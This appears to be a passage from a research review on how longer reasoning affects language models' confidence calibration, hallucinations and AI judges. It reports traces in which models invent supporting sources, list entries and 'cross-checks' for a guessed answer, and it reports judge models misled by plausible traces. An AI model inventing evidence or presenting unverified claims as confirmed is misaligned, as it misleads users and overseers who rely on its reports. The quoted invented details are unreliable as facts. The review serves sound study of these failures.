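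Zeng and colleagues also examined trace length, using science questions. After longer traces, models were less accurate and stated less confidence, especially DeepSeek-R1. ECE showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models. As with token probabilities, the lower confidence could come from harder questions instead of the extra text. Only an experiment that sets the trace length can separate these explanations.

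### Making the same model reason for longer

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning depth. At each depth, the models answered questions from five collections and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers set the depth with OpenAI's effort levels for o3-mini and with token budgets they estimated to be equivalent for Claude.

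Mei and colleagues found that, averaged across the five collections, both accuracy and calibration improved with reasoning depth, although they write in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high depth and ECE fell by 5.5%. Neither changed much on StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps but were fairly easy for the models. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

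The GPQA figures suggest that stated confidence rose there too, even though calibration improved. Accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points, so overconfidence would have fallen by the same amount if stated confidence had not changed. ECE fell by only about half as much. Assuming that both figures are in percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about five points. Deeper reasoning thus seems to have raised confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, and calibration improved only on GPQA, where accuracy rose more than confidence.

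The strongest evidence of inflated confidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence in wrong answers. From low to high depth, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. As depth increased, more answers also received confidence ratings between 85% and 100%, and those rated from 90% to 95% were right less often.

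This comparison keeps the questions fixed but lets the answers change, so the increase may come partly from growing confidence in the same wrong answer and partly from switching to other wrong answers that are easier to defend.

In a trace from the same study, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. The model reasoned that the two were contemporaries in the early 1960s, considered how old Serra would have been, and answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. The biographical reasoning narrowed the possibilities to a plausible period but gave no evidence for a particular year.

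Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard questions, longer reasoning makes a model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely path. This fits the token-probability experiments, but they couldn't observe the token probabilities of these commercial models. They also found that at greater depth, the models more often failed to give their answer in the required format, especially on scientific questions, so the averages at high depth leave out more responses.

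### Rating the confidence of experts

Longer reasoning also made a model more overconfident on a different kind of task. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could predict the hidden confidence labels on statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The scientists who write the reports label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. A similar test used the World Health Organization's ratings of whether 1,053 substances and other exposures cause cancer.

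The researchers varied the reasoning budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that larger budgets consistently worsened its calibration, and that beyond a modest budget extra reasoning brought diminishing and then negative returns. In this study, overconfidence means choosing a higher label on the scale than the scientists did, which a model could do while being quite unsure of its choice. The result therefore shows that long reasoning can make scientific claims seem better supported than they are. This is related to, but different from, inflated confidence in a model's own answers.

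On the climate statements, reasoning models as a group were not clearly more overconfident than ordinary ones, so the harm came from lengthening the reasoning of one model. Lacombe and colleagues converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was right 48.7% of the time and chose labels that were 0.07 too high on average. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, was right 44.0% of the time, and its labels were 0.28 too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its best reasoning budget, was right 45.0% of the time, and its labels were 0.27 too high.

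When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information limits calibration more than reasoning does. Their test probably exaggerates the benefit of search, because the reports are public and print the confidence label right after each statement. The model could find the label without weighing the evidence.

### An experiment in which longer reasoning helped

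Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, reached the opposite conclusion with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that both Yoon and Zeng had tested. They gave it 270 questions, including 126 that required recalling a fact and 134 that required mathematics. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace by cutting it off at a set budget, between zero and 3,500 tokens, or by adding "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. The model then gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

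With no reasoning, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56 across all the questions). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

Part of this improvement came from mathematics, where reasoning also produced more correct answers. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, from 51% with no reasoning to 53% with about 200 tokens, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma report that AUROC kept improving with longer reasoning.

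They explain the improvement by the alternative answers that appear in a long trace, which the model can take into account when it rates its confidence. For example, if the model is asked where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born, proposes Cambridge, and then writes "Wait" and proposes London, the trace shows that it could have given either answer. They compared stated confidence after reasoning with semantic entropy, a method that has the model answer the same question ten times without reasoning, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread. With similar numbers of tokens on factual questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89, only slightly better than the 0.84 for stated confidence.

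To test the explanation, Podolak and Verma gave the traces to a separate model and had it predict the final answer and the confidence in that answer. Its confidence was about as reliable as R1-Distill-Qwen's own. They infer that R1-Distill-Qwen has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and can only summarise the alternatives in its trace. Their results don't fully support this, because the model had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions with no reasoning, so it had some information about which answers were right.

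Reasoning also did little to reduce overconfidence in the experiment. If the 63% of answers that were right had a confidence of 95%, and the rest had a confidence of 80%, average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points above accuracy. Reasoning made the stated confidence a better guide to which answers to doubt, but an answer rated 80% was still usually wrong.

### Why the results disagree

Yoon and Zeng both compared Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which makes it easier to find the source of the disagreement. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Qwen2.5 first, then the figure for the reasoning model. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only over the questions each model attempted.

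| Questions and form of rating | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ten bands (Yoon) | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA, ten bands (Yoon) | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| TriviaQA, plain number (Yoon) | 0.720 → 0.721 | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| NonambigQA, plain number (Yoon) | 0.524 → 0.477 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
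| FreshQA, percentage (Zeng) | 0.352 → 0.363 | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| SimpleQA, percentage (Zeng) | 0.053 → 0.073 | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

How the researchers asked for confidence explains much of the difference. Yoon's main experiment used bands with verbal labels such as "Likely" and "Highly likely". When the same models gave a plain number instead, the large improvement in ECE almost entirely disappeared on TriviaQA and was gone on NonambigQA. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 even went from a lower ECE than GLM-4 with bands (0.209 against 0.246) to a higher one with plain numbers (0.306 against 0.217). Perhaps models can express the doubt in a reasoning trace more easily as a phrase such as "Better than even" than as a number. Mei, Zeng and Podolak all had models give numbers, so their results should be less favourable to reasoning than Yoon's main ones.

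Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the rating in a second turn, after the model had answered, DeepSeek-R1's calibration on SimpleQA worsened, with its ECE rising from 0.324 to 0.551, while the smaller ordinary models became better calibrated. Changing the prompt can therefore affect calibration as much as these studies say reasoning does.

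The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement between studies. On FreshQA, the reasoning model had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5 but a better AUROC, so the same answers support opposite conclusions. On NonambigQA, with confidence stated as plain numbers, ECE barely changed while AUROC rose by almost 0.1. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning improved AUROC, whereas Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning worsened ECE on SimpleQA, and these findings could both be true of the same model. AUROC also has a weakness in these comparisons. When Yoon and colleagues let R1-Distill-Qwen pick its words partly at random, as users normally would, its small advantage in AUROC over Qwen2.5 disappeared, while most of its advantage in ECE remained.

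The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Across the four table rows with numerical ratings, the change in ECE goes from a slight improvement on TriviaQA to a clear worsening on SimpleQA as accuracy falls from 72% to about 5%. Mei and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the length of reasoning. Accuracy can rise as much as confidence only where reasoning can work out the answer. The pattern in the table is only suggestive because it comes from one pair of models tested by two research groups.

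Differences in whether the trace explores alternatives cannot explain the whole disagreement. Yoon's editing experiment is good evidence that exploring alternatives lowers R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence, but Zeng and colleagues tested the same model and found that it was still more overconfident than Qwen2.5 on SimpleQA. Considering several years gives evidence of the model's uncertainty only if the model doesn't then reason its way to confidence in one of them, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2005.

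Larger models may gain more calibration from reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, and in Zeng's experiments only DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest, was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on both factual datasets. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may also gain more. However, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still became more overconfident on SimpleQA when they reasoned for longer.

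The remaining conflict between Podolak's and Mei's results may arise because their experiments started with different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma started with none, and on factual questions much of the improvement came within the first 200 tokens, when rival answers first appeared in the trace. Mei's lowest setting already allowed some reasoning, so that comparison may have missed the early improvement. If so, a model's confidence in a guess falls during a short search for alternatives, then rises again during a long search for support. Testing this would require tracking both ECE and AUROC from zero to several thousand tokens of reasoning, on facts the model doesn't know.

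## How longer reasoning turns an admission of ignorance into a false answer

If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, an instruction to answer only when sure sets that threshold high. If longer reasoning then makes the model more confident in its guesses, more of them would pass the threshold, including false ones.

A small rise in confidence can greatly increase the number of false answers a model gives. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above 70%, and it has false guesses for three questions, with 50%, 60% and 80% confidence. It gives one false answer. If longer reasoning adds 12 points to each guess, the figures become 62%, 72% and 92%, and the model gives two. The average confidence of the answers it gives rises only from 80% to 82%, because the new answer has lower confidence than the first. Researchers who measured confidence only on the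 answers given would see little change, even though the number of false answers had doubled.

The model would also give a second false answer if its confidence stayed the same and the threshold dropped to 55%. So more answers don't prove that the model became more confident. They could reflect what Kumaran describes as a readiness to stand by an answer regardless of its merits.

### Twelve models with longer reasoning

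Zhao and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models in the summer of 2025, on 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES, a collection whose questions often combine several facts. None of the models could search the web. The researchers raised the effort level of five models and the token budget of two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They made the other five, all open models, continue by adding "Wait" up to 12 times. Their main measure was the hallucination ratio:

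Hallucination ratio = wrong answers / all questions

Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so this ratio can fall because a model answers more questions correctly or because it more often declines to answer.

Longer reasoning rarely increased accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about ten times as much at high effort as at low, with almost the same accuracy. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate. The hallucination ratio changed much more, as the table shows for the six models with a clear trend. For models whose false answers increased, the last column gives the share of new false answers that came from questions the model had declined with less reasoning. For the other two, it gives the share of former false answers that became abstentions.

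| Model | Change in false answers on SimpleQA (percentage points) | Share of changes involving an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 | – |
| o3-mini | +12 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10 | 76.5% |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 | 93.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 | 88.8% |

For gpt-oss-20b, the 25-point increase means about 200 more false answers among the 800 questions. High effort led the model to answer questions it had previously declined. It seldom led the model away from a fact it could recall, since only 5% of the new false answers replaced right ones. On FRAMES, too, in all four models whose false answers increased, more than 70% of the new false answers came from questions the model had previously declined.

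Some abstentions would turn into false answers by chance in any repeat of the experiment, but chance cannot explain a net rise of 200. Chance could explain Grok-3 mini's improvement on FRAMES, where the ratio fell by 1.7 points, or about 14 questions.

### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces to find out why it answered more often at high effort. They did not ask the models for their confidence, but in their main example, about John Mylopoulos, the model's wording becomes firmer with each detail it adds in support of 2005. After the half-remembered announcement, it writes that the year "might be correct". After the line on a CV, which it introduces with "maybe", it writes "Yes I think that is correct".

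The model's description of the list of Fellows changes in the same way. Early in the trace, there is only a question about whether Mylopoulos appears in the list under 2005. Later the model writes that the list "indeed" includes the name and that it recalls reading it, and near the end it quotes an entry with a university and country. The trace labels some of these steps double-checking and cross-checking, although each detail comes from the same guess. Some recalled details are impossible, such as a first group of Fellows in 2001 that includes Allen Newell, who died in 1992.

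The model mentions other years, including 2003, 2006 and 2014, but never develops a case for any of them. It drops 2014 because that "seems unlikely". The people in Hirt and Markman's experiments explained how an alternative could come true, which is a much stronger exercise than listing a year and moving on.

The model also lowers its standard for answering. It repeats the instruction to answer only if sure and notes that a wrong year would count as a wrong answer, but then accepts "fairly sure" as enough. Judging by its wording, it became more confident as it lowered this standard.

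In another trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond at a Florida jail in July 2006. With a budget of 512 tokens, it answered $2 million, but the bond was $3,000. The summary of its reasoning describes CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as all confirming the $2 million figure, although the model could not consult any of them.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. The two traces fit that description, but they chose the traces by hand and did not count how many others contained invented support. Their explanation is therefore less well supported than the counts of answers and abstentions.

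### When reasoning made models decline more

Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer false answers with longer reasoning, mostly because they abstained more. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still gave more false answers than two other small open models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. The way the researchers lengthened its reasoning may have contributed to the drop in its false answers. All four models whose false answers clearly increased had an effort or budget setting, whereas the researchers made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continue by adding "Wait", which may itself suggest that something is wrong with the answer.

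Zhao and colleagues also compared five models with reasoning on and off. GPT-5 mini's reasoning can't be turned off, so they used its "minimal" setting, which produces few or no reasoning tokens. The table shows the SimpleQA results, listing the figure without reasoning first. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of right and false answers.

| Model | Right | False | Declined | False among answers given |
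|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 28.6% | 29.1% → 59.3% | 58.3% → 12.1% | 70% → 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 27.8% | 37.5% → 46.0% | 39.5% → 26.2% | 62% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

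With reasoning turned on, three of the five models gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA, and four of the five did on FRAMES. But except for GPT-5 mini, the models' answers on SimpleQA were about as likely to be false as before. Reasoning mainly changed how many questions they answered, with some models answering more and others fewer.

Turning reasoning on in GPT-5 mini (from minimal to low effort) cut false answers on SimpleQA by 42 points, but lengthening it (from low to high) raised them by more than 15 points. One would expect this if brief reasoning exposes the model's uncertainty and longer reasoning leads it to find support for a guess. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, false answers increased in both comparisons.

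A model that declines to answer also misses some questions it could have got right. With reasoning on, the share of SimpleQA questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered rose by 46 percentage points, with right answers up 16 points and false ones up 30. If a false answer counts against the model as much as a right one counts for it, that is a net loss of 14 points. On FRAMES, where reasoning can combine facts, right answers rose by 34 points and false ones by 10, so answering more often clearly helped.

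### Prompts and cut-off reasoning

The 12 models did not all receive the same instructions. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, both declined more than 80% of the questions. So the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini for the answer, and told Claude to use all of its thinking tokens. Neither prompt mentioned "I don't know", so the increase in GPT-5 mini's false answers shows how it behaves when it isn't invited to abstain. Under the stricter prompt, its false answers could not have exceeded 20% of all questions, though it would also have given few correct ones. The rise for gpt-oss-20b is better evidence for the threshold account, because that model was told at every effort level to answer only when sure, and it answered anyway.

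On the Epstein question, Gemini 2.5 Flash used up its budget of 256 reasoning tokens before it reached an answer, and then abstained. Zhao and colleagues think this happened often at small budgets. If so, some of the increase in false answers at larger budgets came from letting the model finish its reasoning rather than from making it more confident. But running out of tokens can't be the only reason it abstained, because it also declined 58% of the SimpleQA questions with reasoning turned off.

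### Facts invented to fit a conclusion

Models also invent supporting facts when the conclusion comes from someone else. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 factual questions, each with a document that contradicted the right answer. Some models that accepted the document also claimed to know that it was correct. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. When another document described "Load" as a platform game, the model wrote that a video game of that name existed, but it had apparently made up the game.

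An automatic search flagged such claims in 15.2% of the responses in which Llama followed the document, and in 3.6% to 6.2% for the other seven models. About 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms, so Llama's real rate is nearer 9%. But roughly two thirds of the responses came from prompts that told the model to rely only on the document, which gave it little reason to claim knowledge of its own. The rate may be higher when models have to choose between the document and their own knowledge.

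Turning on the built-in reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not increase these inventions. Gemini's rate was 4.7% with built-in reasoning and 5.6% without it, and Claude's was 4.2% with it and 4.9% without. Every model wrote step-by-step text in its reply either way, so this comparison tests only the effect of extra reasoning.

Most of the text was also not invented. When asked about Tsutomu Seki's occupation under two different prompts, Claude correctly said both times that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches the guitar. Under one prompt it then accepted a document that called Seki a politician, and under the other it rejected the document. Across all models, traces that reached opposite conclusions about the same question were almost as similar to each other as traces that reached the same conclusion. The facts listed in a trace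 may therefore have little to do with its conclusion.

In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) required GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to name ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, with the volume, issue and pages of each. This request was hard to meet with true facts because researchers in these fields publish mostly at conferences. Students then looked up each of the 250 records per condition.

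| Share of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium effort | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, correctly shown as a conference paper or preprint | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely shown as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Paper that does not exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| All details accurate, in a journal or elsewhere | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

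Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the request for journals and listed the conference papers. With reasoning, they complied much more often, partly by changing the facts. In one record, a model assigned a well-known NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and invented a volume and page range. Of the 57 papers the models made up entirely when reasoning, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to invent for any topic.

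The prompt did not allow "I don't know", so the experiment shows how models fail when they cannot abstain. GPT-5.2 gave more records that were fully accurate with reasoning, and its small increase in nonexistent papers could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning always makes records less accurate. Niimi argues that reasoning led the models to distort facts they knew, but did not examine the reasoning traces or check whether each model could cite the same papers correctly without reasoning.

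### Chemistry, where a program can check the reasoning

In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly measured false claims in models' reasoning. They had models design or describe molecules, and a program checked each functional group (a small cluster of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid) mentioned in the reasoning. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and the correct solution.

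The chemistry model Chem-R fabricated 22.6% of its claims, but these fabrications had little to do with whether its answers were right. On one task, about 31% of its exactly correct answers followed a trace with at least one invented chemical group. The researchers also replaced true groups with false ones in the traces of three models, which made 1% to 11% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model and task. Making the same change in the question made 16% to 78% wrong. The models relied mainly on the question, which described the molecule. A question about Mylopoulos's fellowship doesn't hint at the year, so invented details may influence that kind of answer more.

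Li and colleagues then trained Chem-R on 80,000 problems, rewarding a right answer only if the trace contained no fabricated group. The share of fabricated claims fell to 4.3%, while accuracy held up and the traces stayed about as long. Earlier training that rewarded only the answer had barely changed the share, which went from 22.1% to 22.6%. Long reasoning can therefore contain few fabricated claims, even though the original model that reasoned longest also fabricated the most.

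This was a single training run, and the program that supplied the reward also graded the result. The new model wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of cases, up from 14%, so it may have partly learned to settle on a molecule first and then describe it. The method also needs a program that can check each claim, which is possible for a structural formula but not for a half-remembered CV.

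### How training affects factual accuracy

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately reasoning models trained in different ways answer factual questions. Some developers first train the model to imitate example reasoning traces and then use reinforcement learning, while others use only one of these steps. For each of six reasoning models, the table gives the accuracy of its ordinary counterpart first, then its own.

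| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
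| Examples only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models with both steps became more accurate on both collections. Models with only one step mostly became less accurate, though a few improved slightly on one collection.

Some of these models got stuck repeating themselves as they reasoned. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, was asked to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*. It invented a speech about fear and repeated versions of it until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues found such repetition in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses, compared with about 6% for GLM-Z1-32B, which had both training steps. A response that never reaches an answer lowers accuracy just as a false date does, so accuracy figures do not measure fabricated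 facts alone.

The comparison is also only a rough guide to the effect of training, because the models came from different developers and used different data. Calibration followed the same pattern in the models that Yao and colleagues plotted. They measured confidence as the agreement among ten answers to the same question. They also report that models with only one step lost internal information about their own uncertainty. But nine of the ten accuracy figures for that test are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies, so they are probably a copying error and cannot support the claim.

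### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare two models that are identical except that, when uncertain, one always answers "I don't know" and the other always guesses. Suppose that both can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and that a guess on the other 40 is right 10% of the time. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, the first model scores 60 and the second averages 64. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the second model's 36 errors lower its average to 28. Students face the same choice in exams that don't penalize wrong answers, and they often bluff too.

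*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including the science collection GPQA. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to favour models that guess. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring has a more direct effect, because a reasoning trace that ends in "I don't know" gets no reward and so is never reinforced. Models may therefore learn to keep reasoning until they have an answer. That could explain why gpt-oss-20b switched from abstaining to answering so often at high effort, but not why Grok-3 mini abstained more.

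Developers can change the incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model scores better on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models and datasets, that moderate credit for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers. This credit did not severely reduce performance, particularly in larger models.

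### The newest models

Recent independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026 that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was next with 11%, both at high effort. When these models could not give the right answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partial one. By the same formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning would have a rate of 83% on Zhao's SimpleQA questions. The two tests use different questions and instructions, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. Still, the Gemini 4 results show that high effort doesn't force a model to guess.

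A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate either. A very small model without reasoning, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test.

The published results by effort level cover only the top of the range. In the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score (based on right answers minus wrong ones) of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. In the newer one, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. Both figures barely changed with extra effort, but a steady net score can result from equal increases in right and wrong answers, and both models could already reason at length at the lower setting.

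## How a chain of reasoning affects the people and models that judge it

When gpt-oss-20b invented a list entry for John Mylopoulos, the entry became part of the input for its own answer. A person or a second model could read the same reasoning and judge the answer independently. This reader might notice the errors, or might find the answer of 2005 more believable because so many details seem to support it. The effect on readers matters because developers increasingly use models to grade other models' answers, and many chatbots show users their reasoning or a summary of it.

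### Models that judge factual answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge the answers that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection. Qwen3-8B had reasoned about each question before answering. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning trace. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not, without writing any reasoning of their own.

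Only 23.2% of the answers were right, but Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, accepted 57.8% of all the answers without the reasoning trace and 88.0% with it. The table gives acceptance rates separately for wrong and right answers, calculated from the reported results. Each cell shows the rate without the trace, then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
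| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

All seven of the weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace. The three strongest accepted fewer, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use a trace as evidence. But these judges also rejected more right answers. The trace made Claude stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace largely because most of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

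Seeing DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning led strong judges to accept many wrong answers that they had otherwise rejected. The share of its wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%, and the share that Claude accepted rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that these traces looked more plausible and better structured than Qwen's, but they did not test this. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

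### Coherent reasoning from a false start

A reasoning trace can be coherent and still be false, because coherence depends only on how its statements fit together. When Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, it first placed the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot*. It then wrote that the girl might be a fan, named her as Amanda Kessel, and added that she had a connection with the band. After writing "Let me make sure", it repeated the claim and gave Kessel as its answer, but the correct answer is Lisa Stelly.

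A judge that checks only whether each sentence fits the one before will find little wrong with this trace. To reject it, the judge needs correct information about a detail the trace gets wrong, such as the album or the name. The later sentences add no independent evidence because they all assume that the girl is Kessel.

Tu and colleagues also tested which features of a trace affect judges. To make the reasoning less fluent, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. To make it less factual, they made some of these statements false, for example by saying that an orbit takes 100 days. The next table shows the share of all answers that judges accepted when the statements came at the start of the trace.

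| Judge | Original trace | Four true statements added | One of them made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The irrelevant statements had a large effect on most judges, and making one of them false usually added little to it. Making more of them false did not consistently lower acceptance. Statements had less effect at the end of the trace, and GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers when the four true irrelevant statements came last.

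When DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers, it must have rejected nearly all the right ones, since 44.8% of the answers in this set of questions were right. Rejecting more answers therefore didn't make it a better judge. The experiment shows that judges respond to signs of disorder in a trace, even when these have nothing to do with the answer. It provides less evidence about whether they would notice a false detail that does matter, such as an invented line on a CV, because the researchers never altered the relevant facts.

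### When the judge writes its own reasoning

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested judges that reason before giving a verdict. In one task, a model receives a question, some documents and an answer, and decides whether the documents support the answer. The researchers call an unsupported answer a hallucination, so the task tests the model's ability to check an answer against a text, not its recall of facts. They measured confidence as the token probability of the verdict.

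Reasoning raised the accuracy of Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, from 71.9% to 83.0%. But a service that blocks every flagged answer may need to keep false alarms very rare. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold for flagging an answer until the model flagged at most 1% of supported answers, it caught 46.5% of unsupported answers without reasoning and 35.4% with it.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a detector checks 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers and estimates the probability that each one is unsupported.

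| | Direct verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged at a 50% threshold | 75 | 85 |
| Supported answers flagged at a 50% threshold | 25 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Threshold that leaves one false alarm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Unsupported answers flagged at that threshold | 45 | 30 |

The detector makes fewer mistakes when it reasons first, but its false alarms are harder to filter out. Without reasoning, it gives nearly all its false alarms a probability below 85%, so raising the threshold to 85% removes them and keeps 45 correct flags. After reasoning, many of its mistakes are false alarms with a probability of 99%, the same as most of its correct flags, so a threshold high enough to remove them also removes most of the correct flags.

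Chegini and colleagues found this polarization in a related task, detecting unsafe requests. In one case, a user asked for a 60-second video script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe. It then wrote about online scams and "get-rich-quick schemes", and the probability rose to 99%. In false alarms, the average probability rose steadily during reasoning, but this is partly because the researchers selected cases that ended with a high probability. The overall distribution of probabilities, which does not depend on that selection, also moved towards 0% and 100%.

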